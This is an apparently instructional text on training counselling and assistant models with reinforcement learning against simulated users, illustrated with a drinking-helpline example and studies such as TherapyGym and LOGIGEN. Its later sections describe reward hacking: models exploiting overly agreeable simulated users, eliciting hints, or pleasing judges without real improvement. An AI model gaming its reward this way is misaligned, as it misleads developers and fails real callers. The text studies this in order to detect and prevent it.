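The simplest option is to score the transcript. The reward model reads the finished call and returns one number, such as 0.3 for call C, in which the counsellor didn't ask the safety question. The simulated caller takes part in the conversation but doesn't rate the call. This suits checking whether the counsellor followed a protocol, because callers usually can't tell when a step was left out.

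*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward directly from the simulated user rather than from a separate reward model. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply made the user feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100. Conversations last up to ten turns and end early if the score falls to zero.

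This training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on that test at the time. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. But the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that particular simulated user rates highly. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because each change follows from written reasoning. That word seems too strong, because a language model writes the reasoning and nobody can check it the way they would check arithmetic.

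When a conversation has to follow a protocol, the caller's mood should be at most part of the reward. A man who drove home drunk may well feel better if nobody asks about it. In RLVER, models praised users and expressed deep empathy far more often after training, but still rarely gave advice. That may be right for a supportive friend, but a call to the drinking line also has to cover danger and end with a plan.

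Wang and colleagues also trained models with a stricter, more reserved simulated user, who accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. These models were worse counsellors than those trained with the ordinary user, even when the test used the stricter one. On that test, models that wrote out their thinking before each reply scored 44.7 after training with the strict user and 59.6 after training with the ordinary one. Without the thinking step, the scores were 25.9 and 47.7. The researchers suggest that a very strict user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn what works.

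### How GRPO uses the scores

RLVER's best model learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict how well a conversation will go. Replies get credit for doing better than predicted. The second model is usually about as large as the first, which makes training expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the prediction with the average score of several attempts at the same task. For the drinking line, one update has five steps:

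1. The developers pick a caller profile and have the current model hold several calls with that caller.
2. The reward model scores each finished call.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each call's score. The result is the call's advantage.
4. It attaches that advantage to every word the counsellor wrote in the call. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The caller's words don't count, because the caller isn't being trained.
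5. It adjusts the model to make words with a positive advantage more likely and words with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the four calls scored earlier were all with the same caller. Their average is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4)/4, or 0.625.

| Call | What it missed | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 1.0 | +0.375 |
| B | The plan | 0.8 | +0.175 |
| C | The safety question | 0.3 | −0.325 |
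| D | The topic, permission and the plan | 0.4 | −0.225 |

The calls need to share a caller because some callers are harder to counsel than others. Good counselling with a hostile man might score 0.6, and lazy counselling with a cooperative one 0.8. Comparing those two scores would discourage the better counselling. Even with one profile, the simulated caller's answers vary between calls, so part of each advantage is luck. *DeepSeekMath* averaged over 64 attempts at each problem, while TherapyGym, like the example, used only four conversations per patient.

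Clipping and a penalty for moving away from the starting model both keep each update small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20% and the model gave a word a 10% chance during the call, raising that chance above 12% does not improve the training objective any further. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that developers can drop the penalty in mathematics, where a rule checks the answers, but that it helps when the reward comes from a learned model, which is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on. The drinking line's judge is a prompted model that the team checked on 120 calls, so the same reasoning favours keeping the penalty.

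The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The standard deviation for calls A to D is 0.286, so call C's advantage becomes −1.14. With another caller, three calls might score 1.0 and the fourth 0.8 because it misses only the plan. The fourth call is only 0.15 below the average, but the standard deviation is 0.087, so its advantage becomes −1.73. Training would therefore penalize that call's vague ending more than call C's failure to ask about drunk driving.

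Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drops the division and uses the plain differences in the table. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all attempts at a hard task fail, the division amplifies the rare success, which may be just what the model needs to learn from. For the drinking line, the plain differences seem better because the team chose the 0.5 penalty deliberately.

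Dr. GRPO also changes how the algorithm treats length. The original averages over the words in each attempt, so a long bad attempt is penalized less per word than a short one, and the model can learn to reduce the penalty by writing more. In mathematics experiments, answers kept getting longer under the original algorithm even after the reward had nearly stopped rising, and Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's replies grow longer without getting better.

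No variant helps when every call in a group gets the same score, because all the advantages are then zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such a group contributes nothing to the update. The safety gate described earlier has this problem, which may also be part of why training with RLVER's strict user improved the model so little.

### Blaming every turn for one missing question

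GRPO gives every word in a call the same value, regardless of how good that part of the call was, which is an example of the credit assignment problem. In call C, the counsellor agreed on a topic, asked permission, restated the caller's point and ended with a good plan. GRPO still discourages all of it, at −0.325 per word, because the counsellor never asked about safety. Call D's one good question about driving gets −0.225 per word, while the vague ending of call B gets +0.175.

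Comparing several calls partly solves this problem. For each behaviour, adding up the advantages of the calls in which the counsellor did it shows how strongly training encourages or discourages that behaviour overall.

| Behaviour | Calls that contain it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about safety | A, B, D | +0.325 |
| Agrees on a topic | A, B, C | +0.225 |
| Asks permission | A, B, C | +0.225 |
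| Closes with a plan | A, C | +0.05 |
| Restates the caller's point | A, B, C, D | 0 |

The safety question gets the strongest push, as the team intended. Restating gets none because all four calls contain it, so comparing them can't show whether it helped. The plan gets almost none because one of the two calls with a good plan happened to be call C. Irrelevant habits also get credit. If the counsellor in call A opened with "thanks for picking up the phone", that phrase gets +0.375. Such accidents cancel out over thousands of calls, but they slow learning.

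Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, used the simulated user's changing state to give each reply its own credit. Their simulator tracks how upset the user is and how willing to engage, both from 0 to 100. The final state determines the reward for the conversation, where 0 means no change, +100 means the best realistic outcome for that scenario and −100 a clear breakdown. The change after each reply then adjusts that reply's share:

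advantage of a reply = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (change after this reply − average change per reply)

The change is the average improvement on the two scales, divided by 100. Suppose the counsellor's five replies in call C moved the caller by +0.02, +0.02, −0.03, +0.01 and +0.03, an average of +0.01. Starting from −0.325, the replies get −0.175, −0.175, −0.925, −0.325 and −0.025. The third reply gets by far the lowest value, and the average over the call is still −0.325.

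Subtracting the average keeps the credit from changing how good the whole conversation appears to be. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the score from −22.4 to +22.4. The score reached +10.0 without the subtraction and −4.9 with the conversation's reward alone. The method also divides by the group's standard deviation, but never by less than 0.1, to avoid the exaggeration described above. Removing that floor cut the final score to +14.4.

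With a simulated user from another model family, the trained model scored +16.6, up from −23.7 before training, so the improvement was not specific to one simulator. The score was lower than the +22.4 with the original simulator, mostly in comforting people and building rapport, where the two simulators may rate warmth differently. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) similarly gives each turn separate credit when training the simulated user, and also keeps the average across turns equal to the conversation's advantage.

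This kind of credit still doesn't fix call C. It penalizes the third reply for annoying the caller, which has nothing to do with the counsellor's failure to ask about driving. Avoiding an awkward subject may even improve a caller's mood. The omission also can't be assigned to a single turn, since the counsellor could have asked at several points.

### Playing the conversation forward

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of a reply by letting the conversation continue. Suppose the counsellor in call C could use their third reply either to start planning or to ask about driving. The developers continue the call several times from each reply with the simulated caller and average the scores. If the calls average 0.4 after the planning reply and 0.9 after the question about driving, the model is trained to score the question 0.5 higher at that point. Both sets of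 calls share the same first two replies, so the difference is not attributed to them.

The drawback is that trying four versions of each of the counsellor's five replies, with three continuations each, takes 60 partial calls, compared with four whole calls for GRPO. Wu and colleagues therefore look only a few turns ahead, and found that two turns gave a good balance between quality and computation. Two turns could be too few to judge whether the counsellor follows a protocol, since they might ask about safety four turns later. Calls to the drinking line are short enough to simulate to the end.

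Wu and colleagues used this method to train a model to help with writing, programming and mathematics. The reward combined task success with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. In one programming example, a judge that scored only the immediate reply gave a higher score to an answer full of unconfirmed assumptions, whereas simulating the rest of the conversation gave a higher score to a reply that asked what the user wanted.

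They then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Their training raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, which is good evidence that a training signal from simulated users can benefit real people. But some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. In a separate question-answering test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also did so on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

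Phan and colleagues get feedback on single replies without replaying anything. They turn the user's reactions, and the private thoughts that their MIMESIS simulator writes, into coaching notes. The agent learns from the notes during training but never sees them during a conversation. Unlike a number, a note can describe what was wrong with a reply, but only if the user noticed the problem.

### Better and worse pairs

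Developers can also collect simulated conversations once, sort them into pairs and train on the pairs with DPO, the method DIAL used on its simulated users. From the four example calls, they might pair A as the better with C as the worse. DPO then makes A's words more likely relative to C's. This offline training is simpler because the simulated caller and reward model don't have to run while the counsellor learns. It has the same credit problem when the pairs are whole calls, since C's good restatement counts as part of the worse example. Wu and colleagues avoid this by pairing replies that continue the same conversation.

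The larger weakness is that the pairs come from the model as it was before training. If that model never asks about safety, no pair can show that asking is better. As the model changes, the pairs correct mistakes it no longer makes and miss its new ones. *DeepSeekMath* compared imitating correct answers from the starting model with imitating correct answers from the model as it improved. The two methods worked about equally well early on, but imitating the newer answers worked clearly better later. Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference when they went on to make new pairs during training. The interactivity score on document writing rose from 82 to 92, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 15.5% to 16.5%.

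### TherapyGym from expert ratings to trained model

Huang and colleagues combined all the parts in TherapyGym. Its 993 expert ratings cover 116 dialogues, but the two CBT practitioners both rated only 23 of them, so the agreement figures are rough. The team dropped the two skills with agreement of 0.35 or lower from the reward but kept interpersonal effectiveness, which had agreement of 0.37 ± 0.33. Chance may therefore have partly decided which skills the model was trained on.

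The best judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a scoring guide and short examples of each skill. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores, close to the 0.58 between the two practitioners. The correlation was much lower for setting an agenda, at 0.30. The judge flagged 21 of the 26 dialogues in which the practitioners saw a failure to address a crisis, but it also flagged 31 in which they saw none.

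Training took 280 updates. Each used 16 of the 13,093 patient profiles and four conversations per profile, for 17,920 conversations in total. GRPO compared the four conversations with each patient, using its original version, which divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The run took under four and a half hours and cost about $700, including $576 for the judge. Having experts score the same conversations would have taken 4,480 hours and cost $672,000, at the 15 minutes per reading and $150 an hour assumed for the drinking line.

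The practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the original scale from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory, that is a rise from 0.9 to 3.4. The skill of focusing on the patient's key thoughts improved most, from 0.13 to 0.67. Homework remained the weakest skill, at 0.36.

The fall in average safety violations from 0.38 to 0.20, mentioned earlier, came from two kinds of violation. The model failed to address a crisis in 50% of conversations before training and still in 20% afterwards. Failures to address serious problems with daily functioning fell from 80% to 40%. Failures to address abuse stayed at 20%, and neither version gave medical advice.

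The team also trained a model without the safety penalty. According to the judge, its skill score was 0.53, slightly below the 0.59 with the penalty, and its violation rate was 0.43. The violation rate was 0.13 with the penalty and 0.38 before training. The model trained without the penalty failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 10% with the penalty. So more skilful replies alone don't explain the improvement in safety, and even a penalty of 0.1 had a large effect.

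Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which often became negative and limited the model's exploration too much. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a negative reward isn't harmful by itself. The judge's false alarms may be a better explanation, since with a larger penalty each false alarm lowers the reward more.

### Comparing GRPO with imitation, pairs and a better prompt

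To see whether a simpler method would have done as well, Huang and colleagues started from the same model and tried three alternatives. The judge scored the results on the nine rewarded skills.

| Method | What the model learned from | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | A two-sentence prompt | 0.228 |
| Imitation | Human therapists' replies in counselling transcripts | 0.147 |
| Offline preferences (DPO) | The best and worst of four conversations per patient | 0.342 |
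| Prompt optimization (GEPA) | Nothing, but software rewrote the prompt using the judge's feedback | 0.493 |
| GRPO | New conversations throughout training | 0.593 |

The comparison with DPO is the fairest, because it used the same reward and about 18,000 judged conversations. DPO's weaknesses are consistent with the problem with old pairs. The untrained model almost never set an agenda or gave homework. After DPO, it scored 0.017 and 0.000 on these skills, compared with 0.417 and 0.167 after GRPO. The starting model probably produced too few good examples to form useful pairs, while GRPO could reinforce a rare success and then generate more like it.

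Training the model to imitate transcripts of human counselling made it worse than no training. One likely reason is that the therapists in those transcripts didn't have to fit an agenda, the therapy and homework into five replies. Imitating good ten-turn sessions would have been a closer comparison, and this result is weak evidence of how well that would work.

Prompt optimization, which rewrites the prompt without changing the model, achieved 73% of GRPO's gain and beat GRPO on homework, with 0.342 against 0.167. The original prompt contained only instructions to act as a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise, so the starting score may have been low largely because the prompt didn't describe what the judge was scoring. A team should try a detailed prompt before training the model, and measure the benefit of training against that prompt's score.

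### Other simulators, other judges and keyword stuffing

The trained model also did better with two simulated patients not used in its training, Consistent MI (the motivational interviewing client with explicit states described earlier) and SimPatient. In 20 sessions per model with Consistent MI, the average over all eleven skills rose from 0.193 to 0.585, and safety failures fell from 0.088 to zero. With SimPatient, the average rose from 0.161 to 0.620, and safety failures fell from 0.163 to 0.038. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend only on quirks of the training patient.

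The two skills left out of the reward also improved. The guided discovery score, for example, rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7 with both simulated patients. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned more than it was rewarded for. The gains could equally reflect the halo effect that Young and Beck complained about in human raters, with the judge giving high marks for everything once a session looks like competent CBT. The practitioners agreed too little on guided discovery for their ratings to show which explanation is right.

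The same judge used in training scored all of these sessions. When two judges from other model families scored 30 conversations from before training and 30 from after, o3-mini's average rose from 0.436 to 0.763 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.311 to 0.790. The outside clinician's average rose from 0.189 on ten conversations from before training to 0.689 on ten from after. The judges and clinicians scored the untrained model differently, but they all scored the trained one much higher.

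To test whether jargon alone could raise the judge's score, the team rewrote two or three therapist replies in each of 320 sessions, adding CBT terms without improving the therapy. The average number of these terms rose from 1.87 to 6.38 per session, while the score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the replies longer without adding jargon gave a score of 0.227. Neither of these crude tricks raised the score, but the team chose them in advance, whereas training a model on thousands of conversations can reinforce any pattern that the judge scores highly.

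The judge also ranked a good counselling session above a bad one 93% of the time in a public dataset of 110 high-quality and 23 low-quality sessions. The dataset, AnnoMI, consists of demonstrations of good and bad motivational interviewing, although Huang and colleagues describe them as real therapy sessions. Telling a deliberately bad demonstration from a good one is much easier than ranking four attempts by the same model.

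### What TherapyGym leaves untested

The improvement in the practitioners' ratings is too large to be chance, even with only 20 conversations per condition, but those conversations may not represent real therapy well. Each has just five replies from the therapist, while the rating scale was written for full sessions. A model that sets an agenda, asks for feedback and assigns homework in five replies may score well but feel rushed to a distressed person. The training also doesn't show whether the model could keep up good therapy for 50 minutes.

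The two practitioners co-wrote the paper. They weren't told which model had produced each conversation, but a therapist that suddenly sets agendas is easy to recognize, so they may have been able to guess. The outside clinician, who had no stake in the paper, saw an even larger difference, though one person's ratings of 20 sessions are weaker evidence than a panel's would be.

No real patient talked to the trained model. To check the simulated patients, an annotator matched 40 conversations to ten candidate profiles and got all 40 right. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulation is valid. It shows that the simulated patients stick to their profiles, but they may also reveal themselves too readily, because many real patients would still be hard to read after five short answers. The psychiatric intake study, in which psychiatrists played the patients, is a harder test.

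### A project that abandoned GRPO

Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, tried to train a small model in acceptance and commitment therapy, which aims to change how people relate to difficult thoughts instead of removing them. The plan included GRPO with language-model judges supplying the reward, but Tahir dropped GRPO because of repeated training failures and the computing cost. Tahir blames the failures on the model's size and the difficulty of creating a smooth reward.

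The project instead used 50 simulated therapy transcripts, the best of 100 by Tahir's own ratings. It trained one set of models to imitate them and another with ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference for good replies over rejected ones. Each model then completed 150 simulated sessions of 25 turns. On fidelity to the therapy, the ORPO models scored about 29.5, the untrained models 26 to 27, and the imitation-only models 22 to 25. Empathy scores followed the same order.

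As in TherapyGym, imitation therefore did worse than no training. The ORPO result is encouraging for a team with little money, but the judge may have favoured a familiar style, because one version of Mistral-Large wrote the training transcripts and another judged the sessions. The project also had no working GRPO run, so it can't show whether ORPO or GRPO is better.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failures. Tahir's model had three billion parameters, and TherapyGym's GRPO training raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.09 to 0.29, although its four-billion-parameter model reached 0.59. The reward seems at least as likely a cause. TherapyGym adds up scores from 0 to 6 on nine skills, which allows 55 different totals even before the safety penalties, so four conversations rarely tie. If a judge gives every attempt by a weak model the same low mark, GRPO can't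 learn from them because it relies on differences between scores.

The drinking line could run into this problem because its five yes/no items and safety penalty allow only ten scores. A counsellor that misses the same three items in every call would get four identical scores and learn nothing. The team could score the quality of each step in addition to whether it was done. It should also put the protocol in the prompt and check before training that the model already meets each item in at least some calls.

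## How a model comes to exploit its simulated user

GRPO reinforces replies that score well with the simulated caller used in training, whether they do so because they are good counselling or because the simulated caller has some habit that real callers lack. A model whose scores rise through such habits is exploiting its simulator. Simulated users are generally more patient, cooperative and predictable than people, so the model has many such habits to exploit.

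Suppose the simulated caller on the drinking line accepts any plan, and the judge gives credit whenever the caller agrees to one. The counsellor model can spend two replies asking what the caller has already tried and then help him choose a step, or it can immediately tell him to drink only at weekends. It gets credit for a plan either way.

| How the counsellor reaches a plan | Simulated callers who accept | Real callers who would accept |
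|---|---|---|
| Explores first | 90% | 60% |
| Proposes one at once | 98% | 25% |

Before training, the counsellor explores first in four calls out of five, and about 92% of simulated callers and 53% of real ones would end the call with a plan. Training reinforces immediate proposals because they win slightly more agreement from simulated callers and leave more replies for the other items. If the counsellor ends up always proposing at once, the share rises to 98% for simulated callers, which raises the training score, but falls to 25% for real ones. This can happen without the model detecting that the caller is simulated.

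*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who is supposed to get a refund but gives in and accepts store credit. In the paper's tests, open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters played the users and failed on 10% to 40% of the separate parts of their goals. The researchers also read about 50 conversations to classify the failures. A third involved forgetting or mixing up parts of the goal, and 23% contradicted the customer's instructions. One customer had no credit card details to hand and made some up when the agent asked. An agent that practised with this customer would learn that asking for a card always works.

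Their remedy is to split the goal into parts, have a language model update the status of each part after every turn, and show the simulated user the updated list before its next message. This raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning the simulator on the resulting conversations increased the gain to 11.0 points, and reinforcement learning increased it to 14.1. The 41-year-old man's list could include "won't give up Friday drinks with colleagues", which would make him less likely to agree to a plan that rules them out. However, these gains are in the simulator's behaviour, and a simulated caller who keeps to his goals can still be far too patient.

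### A bound on the simulator gap

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far a model's results with a simulator can differ from its results with people:

|*J*<sub>real</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>sim</sub>(π)| ≤ *R*<sub>max</sub> × Σ (*H* − *i*) δ<sub>*i*</sub>, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *H* − 1

- π is the trained model, frozen at one point in its training.
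- *J*<sub>real</sub>(π) is the total reward the model would earn in an average conversation with real users, and *J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) is the same total with simulated users.
- *H* is the number of turns, counting one reply from the model and the user's response as one turn. The turns have numbers *i* from 0 to *H* − 1, so *H* − *i* is the number of turns remaining, including the current one.
- *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward or penalty that a single turn can bring.
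- δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the simulator's error at turn *i*. For every message the user could send next, take the difference between the probability that a real user sends it and the probability that the simulator does, ignoring the sign. Add up these differences, then average the total over the situations the model reaches with real users. The result is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one that never sends anything a real user would.

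The proof compares the two kinds of conversation turn by turn. They start out the same, and turn *i* adds at most δ<sub>*i*</sub> to the difference between them. This difference carries over to later turns, so an error in one turn can distort the reward in that turn and every later one.

Suppose the maximum reward per turn is 1 and the error is 0.02 at every turn, meaning that the simulated and real users would send different messages about once in a hundred turns. Over ten turns, the numbers of turns remaining add up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, so the gap is at most 55 × 0.02, or 1.1 out of a possible 10. Over twenty turns, they add up to 210, so the gap is at most 4.2 out of a possible 20. Doubling the length therefore almost quadruples the possible gap and raises its share of the available reward from 11% to 21%.

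The bound assumes the worst case, in which every difference between the simulated and real user reduces the model's reward as much as possible. A simulated caller who types "I suppose so" where a real one would type "yeah, I guess" adds to the error, though the difference doesn't matter to the counsellor. People can word almost any answer in thousands of ways, so the error for free text would probably be close to 2, and the bound would then exceed the maximum possible reward. The formula shows why long conversations are riskier, but a team can't use it to calculate its own gap.

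The steep growth with length also depends on giving a reward at every turn. If the judge scores the call only once, at the end, the same proof gives a limit equal to the maximum score times the plain sum of the errors. For the drinking line's five caller messages, that is 5 × 0.02 × 1, or 0.1.

The bound applies only to a frozen model, which is a more serious limitation for training. Before training, the counsellor seldom proposes a plan at once, so the simulated caller's unrealistic reaction to instant plans hardly affects the average error. Training makes instant plans common, and the error grows even though the simulator hasn't changed. Training moves the model towards situations where the simulator is wrong in the model's favour. A simulator that passed every check before training can therefore be a poor one for the trained model.

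### Experiments with a calibrated simulator

Wang and colleagues also tested their argument on a four-billion-parameter model that helped users edit documents and solve mathematics problems. They trained it in three ways: on fixed records of earlier conversations, with a prompted simulator, and with the same simulator after calibration, their term for fine-tuning it on example users' messages. The editing score measures how closely the final document's wording matches a reference version.

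| Training | Editing score | Length of editing conversations (thousands of tokens) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2.5 | 82.3% |
| Fixed records | 33.8 | 3.1 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4.0 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 2.3 | 91.5% |

After only 20 updates, training with the prompted simulator had made the model clearly worse at editing than it was before training. The researchers blame prompted simulators' tendency to accept faulty work and reveal the answer too early. The simulator sees the reference document so that it knows what the user wants, and a model that learns to wait for its hints will do badly with a user who gives fewer. The prompted simulator did not cause this harm in mathematics, where the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was only 2.2 points, within the variation between runs.

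No people took part in the experiment, although the paper describes calibration as matching the simulator to real human behaviour. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, played both the example users and the user in the final test, so the fine-tuned simulator had learned to imitate the same user that the finished model would face. The experiment supports the theory, since results were better when the simulator was closer to the test user, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning brings a simulator closer to people.

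### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did test with people. They trained several copies of a general assistant with three billion parameters, using GRPO, the same two judges and the same scoring guide each time. Only the simulated user differed. All the simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

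- The plain role-player had a prompt telling it to act as a user with a given aim.
- Another role-player took its first message from a real conversation and made up the rest.
- A third had a persona drawn at random, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.
- The fitted simulator had learned from what real users typed in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with chatbots.

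In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better of two unnamed assistants' replies, shown side by side, and the conversation continued from there. They preferred the assistant trained with the plain role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%), and to the one trained with the plain role-player 57.3% of the time.

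Training with the plain role-player therefore produced no improvement that people could detect. But the judges' average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when that role-player was the user, so a developer who looked only at this score would have thought the training had worked very well.

Suh and colleagues then paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One was a second fitted simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations and never used to train an assistant. They also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests with a checklist for each. The table shows gains over the untrained assistant, in points awarded by the judges.

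| Simulator used in training | Gain with that simulator | Gain with the held-out simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 20.0 | 11.9 | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first message | 23.5 | 13.6 | 59.9% |
| Role-player with persona | 20.7 | 15.7 | 61.3% |
| Fitted to real users | 21.6 | 21.7 | 68.4% |

The gains in the first column are nearly the same, so they are of little use for judging which assistant is best. The gains with the held-out simulator rank the four assistants in the same order as WildBench does. The fitted simulator's assistant kept all of its gain with an unfamiliar user, while the plain role-player's assistant lost 40%. Some of the agreement between the last two columns is expected, because the held-out simulator, the fitted simulator and WildBench all draw on WildChat users.

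The table also shows that a second simulator can't replace people. With the held-out simulator, the assistant trained with the plain role-player still appeared to gain 11.9 points, although people saw no improvement. The same judges scored training and this test, so anything the assistant had learned about pleasing them still raised its score. That problem is in the reward model, so changing the simulator can't reveal it.

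Personas and real first messages made role-players more useful but didn't close the gap, and neither did a bigger model. An assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter persona-playing simulator from a newer model family beat the untrained assistant on 63.3% of WildBench requests, compared with 61.3% for the original simulator, a difference that could be chance. Scale did help the fitted simulators, with assistants winning 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time as simulator size rose from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger model that learns from people captures more of what they do.

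When the fitted simulator played the user, the difference between the assistants also grew during a conversation. Both assistants scored lower in later turns, but the scores of the one trained with a role-player fell much faster than those of the one trained with the simulator. When a role-player played the user, the difference stayed about the same. The growing difference is consistent with the bound, since the assistant meets more and more situations that its training didn't include.

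This is the best evidence available that the choice of simulator matters to real users, but it doesn't settle whether the choice matters for following protocols. The participants judged writing help, and on WildBench the fitted simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and close to zero in mathematics and programming. People may also prefer a reply that doesn't follow a procedure. Each result comes from a single trained assistant, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

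The drinking line has no real calls to fit a simulator to, and even a fitted simulator has flaws that a realism test may miss. Gul and colleagues trained their simulator with a detector that is given the user's messages and the task, but none of the assistant's replies. The detector can therefore accept "Okay, I'll try that" as human even when the assistant has just proposed a plan that no real caller would agree to. They also used one assistant model throughout, and note that a simulator should respond naturally to weak assistants as well as strong ones. In training, the assistant goes from weak to strong and may develop very odd habits on the way. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, or starting practice conversations partway through real ones so that the conversations have less time to drift.

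### A customer who is too predictable

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, a language model supplied the reward, so some of the false progress may have come from the judges. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in a customer service experiment by basing the reward on a comparison between the company's database after the conversation and the correct final state. The agent can't raise this reward by winning over a judge, so any shortcut has to work through what the simulated customer says.

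They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, to 0.1 in one run, so that it gave nearly the same answer every time, and to 1.0 in the other, so that its answers varied. Throughout training, they tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had practised with.

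| | Predictable customer (0.1) | Varied customer (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Higher, and faster to rise | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | High, with no decline | Stable, with no decline |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Retail score peaks around steps 600 to 700, then drops sharply | Steady or rising, and eventually the better of the two |

The agent trained with the predictable customer kept earning more reward while it got worse at serving an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues think it had learned phrasings that reliably drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The decline appeared only when GPT-4.1 played the customer, so the agent hadn't become worse across the board. A team that tested only with its training customer would have missed the decline and might well have released the worst version.

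The lesson also applies to the paper's main result. After practising with the varied customer, the main agent solved 79.5% of tasks on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, up from 62.7% before reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and the test, so some of the gain may not carry over to other customers.

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy in this section, since it only means changing a setting. It varies what the customer says more than what the customer is like. A customer who accepts every plan at a temperature of 0.1 will probably still accept most of them at 1.0, but with more varied wording. Zeng and colleagues therefore also propose using several different language models as customers, adding random interruptions and giving customers more varied personas, though they tested only the temperature. Suh and colleagues' results with personas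 suggest that such measures help somewhat.

### Stopping on a held-out simulator

The curve with GPT-4.1 suggests another remedy, which is to stop training when results with a held-out simulator stop improving. Zeng and colleagues didn't try it, but a team that had kept the agent from around step 650 would have avoided the decline in retail. The drinking line could do this with a second simulated caller from another model family. Suppose the average scores develop like this:

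| Updates | Training caller | Held-out caller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The team should keep the counsellor from update 200. If single calls vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 400 calls has a margin of error of about 0.03. The small dip at update 300 could therefore be chance, but the fall by update 400 is too large for that. Scoring all 2,000 calls in the five tests would cost about $64 at the 3.2 cents per conversation that TherapyGym paid for its judge.

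Once the team has used the held-out caller to choose when to stop training, it is no longer an independent test. The team picked update 200 because it had the highest score with that caller, so the score is probably slightly too high. The final test needs another simulator or, better, people. The held-out caller may also share the training caller's faults. Both are prompted language models and are likely to be too polite, so a counsellor that exploits politeness would keep scoring higher with both.

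### Callers who resist

If every simulated caller is agreeable, the team can add some who aren't. *UserLM-R1* (2026) points out that tests of simulated users usually assume a cooperative agent. Its own test includes 220 cases in which the agent tries to make the user give up a goal or accept a bad deal, using one of 11 pressure tactics, such as false urgency or an appeal to what the user has already invested. A similar test would be useful for the drinking line's simulated callers before training. If a simulated caller agrees to a pointless plan because "most people decide right now", the counsellor will eventually learn to use that sentence.

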